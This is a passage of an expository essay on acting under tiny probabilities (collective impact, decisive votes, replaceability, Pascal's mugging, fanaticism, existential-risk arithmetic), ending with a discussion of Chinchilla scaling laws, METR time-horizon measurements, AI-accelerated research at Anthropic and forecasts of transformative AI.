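Some cases don't seem to have a threshold. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) adapts one from Parfit, in which 10,000 people are suffering from thirst in a desert and 10,000 others each have a pint of water to give. A cart will carry the water out and divide it equally, so each pint gives each thirsty person one ten-thousandth of a pint more, a difference nobody could feel. Yet if all 10,000 donors keep their water, the thirsty people get none.

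Parfit thought effects can matter morally even if nobody can perceive them. Kagan finds this hard to believe about pain, since pain is bad because of how it feels. He argues that when many small steps add up to pain, some of them must be perceptible. Suppose a machine has a thousand switches, each of which slightly increases the current through a victim, and we ask him after each switch whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change somewhere, and the switch that changes it makes a difference he can feel. If Kagan is right, this is another threshold case, and each switch has some chance of making a perceptible difference.

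Nefsky isn't persuaded that every case has a sharp threshold, and thinks that even where there is one, the chance of crossing it may be too small to matter in practice. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Many people vote to help get their candidate elected without expecting their own ballot to decide the result, and she thinks they are getting something right.

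On Nefsky's view, as Asker explains it, your act can help bring about an outcome if, when you act, it is possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act as you do, and also possible that it will occur at least partly because enough people do. This excludes some acts that are among an outcome's causes. Suppose passengers are scooping water out of a sinking ship with buckets, but infallible pumps will start just in time if the scooping fails. Even if the scooping keeps the ship afloat, none of the passengers is helping to save it in Nefsky's sense, because the ship was never going to sink.

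Maria can use Nefsky's conditions to judge whether she can help, but not how much effort her help is worth. Whether the river is 50% or 0.001% likely to peak near the top of the wall, it is possible that the town will flood for lack of sandbags. Asker argues that Nefsky's view fails a standard Nefsky sets for other theories, which is that the reason to act should be strong enough that a little convenience doesn't outweigh it. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks requires more than a possibility. He thinks a person is obliged to contribute only if doing so raises the probability of the outcome to an appropriate extent.

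Nefsky thinks we are obliged to do our part enough of the time, but not on every occasion. Someone who cares about the climate needn't justify one drive on a sunny Sunday, but does wrong if they never cut down. This advice is plausible, but people who go by expected value can give it too, since they would first give up the trips they value least.

### The chance of a decisive vote

Elections have a publicly known threshold, and there is plenty of evidence about how close the result is likely to be. Suppose a million other people will vote, and the forecast for one candidate's lead is a bell curve centred on a tie, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The probability of an exact tie is then about 1 in 50,000. If a coin toss settles ties, one more vote for the candidate raises their chance of winning by half of that, or about 1 in 100,000.

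With ten times as many voters, there are ten times as many possible results in the same range, so the chance that one vote decides the election falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. But the result also affects about ten times as many people. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that these two changes roughly cancel, so for a voter who cares about other people, the expected value of voting is about the same in a large election as in a small one. For a voter who cares only about himself, the expected value falls, because his own benefit doesn't grow with the population.

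Suppose the million voters live in a state of two million people, and electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each resident on average, or $200 million in all.

| Forecast lead | Increase in the chance of winning from one vote | Expected benefit to residents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 points | 1 in 2.3 million | about $90 |
| 20 points | 1 in 27 billion | less than 1 cent |

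A larger electorate makes one vote less likely to be decisive, but this is cancelled out by the larger number of people who benefit from a better outcome. A large lead also makes a decisive vote less likely, without adding any benefit to compensate. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Zach Barnett (2020) argues that voting is rational if the average social benefit is at least twice the individual cost of voting and the chance of casting the decisive vote is at least 1 in N, where N is the number of citizens. A close race in this state easily meets the second condition, while a race with a 20-point lead falls far short of it.

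Some people get a much smaller chance by assuming that each voter decides independently, with a known probability of choosing each candidate. If a million voters each have a 51% probability of choosing the favorite, the probability of a tie is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. But this calculation treats the 51% as exact. A late scandal or a polling mistake can make a real forecast wrong by several points for all voters at once, and nearly all of the chance of a tie comes from such errors. Budolfson compares supply chains with elections in which voters have very reliable information about who is ahead, and he acknowledges that voters may not have such information.

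Institutions can also make a vote matter less. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome*, a 2020 blog post about Barnett's paper, points out that an American could cast the deciding vote in a state without changing who becomes president, if the winner doesn't need that state. In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, Liron and Enoch (2023) accept that Barnett's opponents dismissed voting too quickly, but argue that it is unclear how many real elections his argument covers.

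A voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. If she is 75% sure, and choosing the wrong one would do as much harm as choosing the right one would do good, she should halve the figures in the last column. Her vote in the close race is still worth $1,000 to other people. The objection that a 1 in 100,000 chance is too small to count would apply to small probabilities in general, not just to voting.

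### When several causes are each enough

The case of the two assassins who shoot the dictator at the same moment has no hidden threshold. If each is certain that the other will fire and can't miss, neither can save the dictator by refusing.

Parfit held that each assassin still acts wrongly, because her act is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. He limited this to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, since otherwise we could add a passer-by to the group and blame him too. Sartorio (2023) discusses people who make a difference collectively but not individually, and who don't know about each other. They seem clearly responsible for what happens, but it is hard to explain this by what each of them caused.

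Even if we blame both assassins, neither can save the dictator alone. It would help if one persuaded the other to stop, and each has a reason to try.

Overdetermination is also rarely perfect. Suppose each shot has a 90% chance of killing, independently of the other. The dictator then has a 99% chance of dying if both assassins fire and a 90% chance if only one does. An assassin who refuses to fire therefore lowers the risk by nine percentage points, nearly twice the reduction the heart patient got from the treatment.

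It also matters whether the threshold recurs, a distinction Mösenbacher draws in a paper on whether consequentialists can cope with overdetermination. The butcher reaches a new threshold every 25 chickens, so the next is never far away. But a lake's fish stock may collapse only once, and if the villagers are already a thousand fish past that point, one villager who puts a fish back changes nothing.

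### If I don't, someone else will

People often defend harmful work by saying somebody else would do it anyway. The same reasoning makes good work look less valuable. A surgeon who saves twenty lives a year hasn't raised the number of lives saved by twenty if the hospital would otherwise have hired someone who saved eighteen.

The surgeon's effect on the hospital is the number of lives she saves minus the number the hospital could expect to save without her. That second number depends on how likely the hospital is to find a replacement and how good the replacement would be.

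| If she turns down the job | Expected lives saved without her | Her effect |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good surgeon takes it | 20 | 0 |
| A slightly worse surgeon takes it | 18 | 2 |
| There is a 50% chance that the slightly worse surgeon takes it, and otherwise it stays empty | 9 | 11 |
| It stays empty | 0 | 20 |
| A better surgeon takes it | 22 | −2 |

These figures cover only one hospital. In the second row, suppose the slightly worse surgeon, having missed out on the job, goes to a rural hospital that would otherwise have had no surgeon, and saves 18 people there. The two hospitals then save 38 people between them if the better surgeon takes the job, and 18 if she doesn't. She adds 20 lives, though only two of them at her own hospital. We also have to subtract whatever she would have achieved elsewhere. If she left a post where she saved 15 people a year and nobody filled it, her move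 adds only five.

A chemist offered a job at a factory that dumps poison in a river can make the same comparison. Refusing prevents no pollution if someone else starts on the same day and dumps just as much. If the job stays unfilled for a month and the dumping stops during that time, refusing prevents a month's pollution. If the chemist could quietly halve the dumping, taking the job might do more good than refusing it, leaving aside any objection to doing such work at all.

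The chance that someone else will take the job if the chemist refuses depends on how willing the other candidates are, as well as how many there are. Suppose 29 other people are qualified, and each would independently accept with a probability of 10%. The chance that they all refuse, leaving the post empty, is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. If each would accept with a probability of 50%, that chance falls to about 1 in 500 million.

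In a market, we can estimate how many of the purchases some people give up will be made by others, without knowing who those others are. By the figure Isaacs and colleagues use, if people stop buying a hundred chickens, farms raise about 76 fewer. Other people buy roughly the remaining 24 because the price has fallen. So the objection that someone else will buy the chickens anyway is true of about a quarter of them.

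The shopkeeper who sells the heart patient cigarettes can't look up a figure like that, but he can see what happens when he stops selling them. If the patient buys the same packet next door, refusing to serve him has achieved nothing. But if the shop next door closes at six and the patient goes without on some evenings, the refusal has helped, even though the patient still smokes.

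## Can a change in probability be too small to count?

One vote in a close election had a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding it, and was worth $2,000 to the residents because so much was at stake. Some people distrust multiplying such a small chance by such a large benefit. They agree that a 5% chance of saving a man's life is a reason to treat him, but they think a sensible person ignores a chance once it is small enough, whatever is at stake.

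Saying that a change in probability is too small to count is different from saying that it is too small to be worth the effort. Lowering the risk of death by 0.05 percentage points would not have justified the walk to the air-raid shelter, but it would have if death had been ten times as bad. Someone who thinks the reduction is too small to *count* would stay at supper no matter how bad death was.

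### Small risks and small reductions

Suppose a dam has a 1 in a million chance of bursting this year, and a repair would remove the danger. A patient has a 50% risk of dying, and a pill would lower it to 49.9999%. The patient is far more likely to die than the dam is to burst, but the repair and the pill each reduce the risk by one in a million, so they have the same expected value if the stakes are the same.

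The probability that an action makes a difference differs from the amount by which it changes the risk, as the table of heart patients showed. A pill that saved 10% of patients and killed another 10% would have a one in five chance of making a difference to a patient, but it wouldn't change the risk of death.

A harm may also be more probable than it looks, because the estimate could be wrong. Bostrom points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that when a calculation yields a tiny risk, the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation can easily be greater than that risk. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dam's engineers have made such a mistake, and the dam would then have a 1% chance of bursting, the total risk is about 11 in a million instead of 1 in a million.

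### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's main subject is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put the risk at 10% to 20% this century, though he says these estimates rely heavily on judgment. He then asks what it would be worth to lower the risk very slightly:

- If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life.
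- At about a hundred years each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.
- One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.
- The expected gain from lowering the risk by that much is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

So a change that nobody could detect is worth 100 million lives. On the same figures, lowering the risk by one in ten million is worth as much as saving a billion people for certain.

Bostrom calls 10¹⁶ lives the most conservative of his estimates, because it leaves out settling space and running minds on computers. Including them gives him 10⁵² lives. He says that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures multiply out to 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. The gap suggests that people have little feeling for numbers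 of this size.

The calculation assumes that the values of lives can be added together, and that a life matters equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like these have inflated the value of reducing the risk. Bostrom proposes maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb for acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he accepts that there are other moral ends.

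### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how badly this kind of reasoning can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the probability that the man will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres, but Pascal still refuses because he doubts that the man has that much.

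The mugger now claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises him 10¹⁸ extra happy days:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

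The mugger's victim might have done better to stick to his earlier reply, that bigger promises are harder to believe. Suppose his credence that the mugger will give him *N* happy days is never more than 1 in 10*N*. Then no promise has an expected value of more than a tenth of a happy day, and he should keep his wallet. But it is hard to say why his credence should keep falling at that rate, since a mugger with unlimited powers could provide 10¹⁸ days as easily as 10¹⁷.

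Being sceptical about magic may not be enough either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny probability that everyday actions affect what happens to humanity.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he says, we may end up needlessly poor and "on death's door" for the sake of prizes we will almost certainly never get. Nicholas Smith had argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that rationality doesn't require people to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces the idea to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli.

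The simplest version of this proposal doesn't work, because we can divide any outcome into improbable ones. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If we list them separately and ignore each one, the offer is worth nothing.

Barrington adds in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that people who exclude improbable states treat a small risk the same as a much smaller one, and a bad outcome in those states the same as a far worse one. If they excluded states less likely than 1 in 100,000, they wouldn't care whether the dam's risk was one in a million or one in a billion, or whether the dam stood above a barn or a city.

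Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and set aside the most extreme ones at each end, up to the threshold probability. Then we take the expected value of the rest and use the extremes only to break ties.

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, we set aside the possibility that the dam bursts, so the repair isn't worth even a small cost. The pill still counts, because a 50% risk of death is far too large to set aside, and so is 49.9999%. We trim the same amount of probability from each end whether or not the patient takes the pill, so the difference of one in a million remains. The pill would stop counting only if death were so nearly certain that survival was itself among the extremes, for example if the pill raised his chance of living from zero to one in a million.

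A rule that ignores outcomes below some probability doesn't require ignoring small reductions in a large risk. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 10%, lowering it by 10⁻⁸ can count even under that rule. But the part of its value that comes from an astronomically large future may not count if such a future is improbable enough.

One problem with tail discounting is that it makes a chance of saving one life at least as good as a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives if the first probability is just above the threshold and the second is just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including this one, either leads to verdicts much like those it was meant to avoid or makes preferences circular.

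### Grouping trips and people

Someone might instead apply the threshold to the probability that their own action makes a difference. The answer then depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a driver ignores probabilities below 1 in 1 million, and each trip carries a 1 in 10 million risk of a fatal crash. If he decides trip by trip, he never wears a seat belt. But his risk over 50,000 trips is about 1 in 200, so he always wears one if he decides once for his whole life.

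Suppose a million people can each lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in a billion, and their contributions add up. Together they could lower it by one in a thousand, but none of them will act if they each ignore probabilities below one in a million.

According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023), Kosonen compares efforts to prevent extinction to asteroid defense. She argues that we should plausibly consider whether everyone working on the problem together has a non-negligible chance of success, and she thinks they do. She suggests, for example, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

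It isn't obvious why someone who can choose only her own action should consider what the group can achieve, or which group she should consider. Parfit's example of the miners' rescue showed that considering the group's effect can lead people to join a group that doesn't need them. A large enough group can also make almost any contribution look significant. Someone who goes by expected value doesn't need to consider a group, because she already counts each one-in-a-billion change in probability as a millionth of the joint effect.

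Considering many people's choices together does distinguish some long shots from the mugger's offer. If a million people hand him their wallets, the probability that any of them gets the promised days is still about 1 in 10 quadrillion, because all their chances depend on whether this one man has magical powers. But a million small contributions to a sea wall can add up, because each may help at a different water level.

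Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives another reason to treat the mugger differently. Our evidence often isn't precise enough to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and when it isn't, we may have good reason to round down to zero. Pascal said 1 in 10 quadrillion, but he had no evidence that favored this over 1 in 10 quintillion, which would have made the deal a bad one. This doesn't apply to every small probability. For example, we can know that a lottery ticket has exactly a 1 in 50 million chance of winning.

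### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas describe a problem for everyone, including people who reject both expected value and thresholds. Suppose you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you a 0.999 probability of ten years. You accept, and he then offers a 0.999² probability of a hundred years. Each further ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

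| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must be *timid*, be *reckless*, or violate the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A timid theory sometimes permits you to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. A reckless theory requires you to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough.

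In a version about harms, the tickets are for years of suffering. A reckless person would accept many years of suffering for certain to avoid a minute chance of vastly more. A timid person would at some point refuse to shorten the suffering enormously if that made the suffering very slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to accept here, since extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they add up.

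A natural way to be timid is to say that there is a limit to how good things can get, but this makes the value of helping someone depend on how close the world already is to that limit. Relieving poverty today would be worth less if life had gone wonderfully in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt.

Recklessness also has strange results. In the St Petersburg game, you have a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Whatever you win is finite, so if you maximize expected value, you would always trade your winnings for another game. Beckstead and Thomas show that a version of this problem affects every reckless theory, not just expected value. They also argue that a reckless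 person who believes there is any chance of an infinite reward, such as eternal life, should prefer that chance to any finite good.

Wilkinson thinks we should accept long odds, a view he calls fanaticism. Harris's *Summary* of his paper illustrates the choice with a donor who has £1,500. She can buy mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or support computer simulations of brains, which are probably physically impossible but would have enormous value if they worked. Wilkinson agrees that preferring the simulations seems fanatical, but he argues that the alternatives are worse, because they make us refuse attractive trade-offs and can make our rankings absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He adds that they often stop us from ranking gambles the way we already know we would if we learned more.

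His argument doesn't establish which long shot the donor should back, or that the simulations have the higher expected value. And if Pascal's estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion was far too high, learning that fanaticism is true wouldn't help him.

### Caring about one's own difference

Some people refuse long shots because they don't want their effort to be wasted, not because they are worried about vast numbers. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this motive can conflict with wanting the world to go better.

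In one of their examples, Jon hears of a landslide. If it is severe, he can save six people, but fourteen others will die. If it is mild, he can save two, but one other will die. Someone who wanted above all to make a big difference might hope for the severe landslide, but nobody who cared about the victims would.

Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is, so his odd preference does no harm. But being averse to risk in the difference you make can do harm. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people will survive without your help. You can choose plan A, which saves ten more people however the coin lands, or plan B, which saves twenty-one more if it lands tails and nobody if it lands heads.

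| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors if you do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Survivors with plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Survivors with plan B | 10 | 21 |
| Your difference with plan A | 10 | 10 |
| Your difference with plan B | 0 | 21 |

Plan B is better for anyone who cares only about how many people survive, however much they dislike risk. Plan A gives equal chances of 10 and 20 survivors in total, and plan B gives equal chances of 10 and 21. Plan A looks safer because you are sure to save ten people, but to prefer it you have to care about whether the survivors owe their lives to *you*.

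When several people have such preferences, they can do worse as a group. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two people for certain but does a small harm, say as bad as losing a tenth of a life. The risky one saves either four people or nobody, with equal probability. If they both take the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed.

Rio and Renzo each prefer a certain 1.9 to an even chance of 0 or 4, so they both play safe and achieve 3.8 between them. If they had both taken the risk, they would have achieved 4 for certain. They agree that 4 is better than 3.8, and neither is mistaken about the facts. Talking it over wouldn't help while their preferences stay the same. Even if Rio knows that Renzo will take the risk, Rio's own risky project might still save nobody, so he still plays safe.

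Greaves and colleagues don't object to a person who maximizes the expected difference she makes, since she would choose plan B and the risky project. They also suggest that people who insist on a visible success may want their own lives to be meaningful, which is a different aim from benevolence.

Risk aversion about outcomes is different again, and it can favor precautions. People insure their houses because they dislike the thought of losing them, even though most will never make a claim. They would never buy insurance if they disliked only the risk of wasting the premium.

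### Ordinary precautions and extreme cases

Evie, another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, has $1,000 to give away. She could support global health, or try to prevent human extinction with perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. Her case looks like a more extreme version of the others:

| | Probability of making the difference |
|---|---|
| Heart drug that never kills | 1 in 20 |
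| Maria's sandbags | 1 in 1,000 |
| One vote in the close race | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bostrom's reduction in existential risk | 1 in 100 million |
| Pascal's wallet | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Evie's $1,000 | 1 in a trillion trillion |

The heart patient doesn't have to choose between timidity and recklessness, because taking the drug can be right under either. He is weighing mild side effects against a 5% chance of saving one life. The same goes for Maria and the voter, whose stakes are large but familiar. People in these cases can go wrong by ignoring small contributions one at a time, or by caring too much about whether their own contribution turns out to matter.

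Without astronomical stakes, Evie's donation has almost no value. Even if she could save Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a one in a trillion trillion chance of doing so would be worth only a hundred-millionth of a life. The future would have to contain at least 10²⁴ lives for her gift to do as much good in expectation as saving one person today, so her decision depends on whether to act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

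Bostrom's own example is less extreme. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, lowering the risk of extinction in their lifetimes by one millionth of one percentage point saves 80 lives in expectation. That would be well worth $1 million but not $100 billion, though we might not be able to tell whether the money had lowered the risk at all.

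## Do scaling trends fix what happens with AI?

Researchers can predict some facts about an AI system before anyone builds it. A language model, which is a program that learns to predict text, makes better predictions as it gets bigger and learns from more text. The improvement is regular enough for researchers to describe it with formulas called scaling laws. AI systems' scores on tests of ability have also risen fairly smoothly for years. Many people conclude that very powerful AI is coming on a schedule, and some go on to conclude that nobody can change how it turns out.

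### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of training more than 400 models. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, a model they built in the same project:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, which is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.
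- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens the model learns from.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and *a* describe how the error due to limited size shrinks as N grows.
- B and *b* do the same for limited data.

The original estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The loss is a logarithm, so a loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave a probability of about 14% to the token that came next.

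Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A company with ten times the computing power could therefore multiply both N and D by about 3.2.

| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |
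| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Small improvements in prediction can accompany large improvements in what a model can do, but the formula doesn't predict which tasks the model will learn. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance even on language tasks. The formula also has no term for whether the model will deceive its users.

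### The inputs are decisions

The formula has no term for time either. It gives the loss if someone trains a model of a certain size on a certain amount of text. Whether anyone does so depends on people paying for the chips, supplying the power and collecting the text. Charts can plot AI progress against dates only because people have kept increasing these inputs year after year.

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula in order to make a decision. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power, C, should it train a bigger model or use more text? *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the answer by substituting C/(6N) for D and finding the N with the lowest loss. That happens when:

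aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ

The best model size N then grows in proportion to C raised to the power b/(a + b). If a and b are about equal, this power is about a half, so size and data should grow at the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, most large models of the time were trained on far too little text.

The published estimates didn't quite fit this advice. Chinchilla's own figures give 0.028 on the left of the equation and 0.046 on the right, so the model was too big for its data. For the same computing power, the formula gives a best size of only 40 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traces the mismatch to a fitting program that stopped too early and to rounding, which biased the published values further. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required over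 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500.

The corrected fit supports the original advice. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) finds a margin of about 0.045 on the power b/(a + b), more than forty times the published margin, but the estimate is still centred on a half. A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't extrapolate well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on models that used more computing power than the ones it was fitted to, and its predictions got worse as the gap grew.

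Companies also depart from the rule on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many customers may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The loss can even help people decide how fast to develop AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of its models over time and has suggested using it for this purpose.

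### How regular is progress?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by task length, which is easier to understand than loss. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people would take to do each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

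If the horizon grows exponentially, it doubles in a fixed time. But METR's estimate of that time depends on which years it includes. The last two columns below follow from the doubling times by arithmetic:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Where a 320-minute horizon would be in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 255 hours |
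| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the prediction in the first row is for tasks that take less than two weeks, and the prediction in the last row is for tasks that take about forty weeks. Both predictions are consistent with the same measurements.

Growth seems to have sped up around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same update, puts it at about 3 times a year before then and about 10 times a year since. The post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of the computing power that companies buy. If that is right, the faster growth came from a change in how companies used their computing power and can't continue once that change is complete.

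Forecasters who expected the old trend to continue have had to revise their forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster guessed 24 to allow for a faster recent trend. A month later, that already looked too low. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

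Some of the change may come from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, also leaves out some models.

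The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can do may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models went through the easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so their progress in those years may look faster than it was.

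Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no natural unit. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

### AI that speeds up AI

The trend could steepen again if AI systems help to build their successors. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to see whether this was happening. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the researchers concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

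Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR said its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to mark. It discounted polls in which Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because they had put little effort into their answers and because how fast one person works is not a measure of how fast the company progresses.

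Two weeks later, METR released results for publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

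Ramez Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks at a company, where the work is messier, than on tests that a computer can mark. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam has hardly any comparable data from Anthropic, so he can't tell whether METR was wrong about that company.

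### One set of trends, two dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

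Someone could accept the same charts and still expect a much later date. Suppose a more cautious forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist by 2100. If it does, she thinks it is equally likely to arrive before 2050 or after. Her chance for 2050 is then:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The AI Futures Project's range for the end of 2027 already includes that figure.

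Experts have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before, so she may be too cautious. But the AI Futures Project has been wrong too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Nine months after that grading, they were surprised by how fast progress was. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, which they had published in August, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report.

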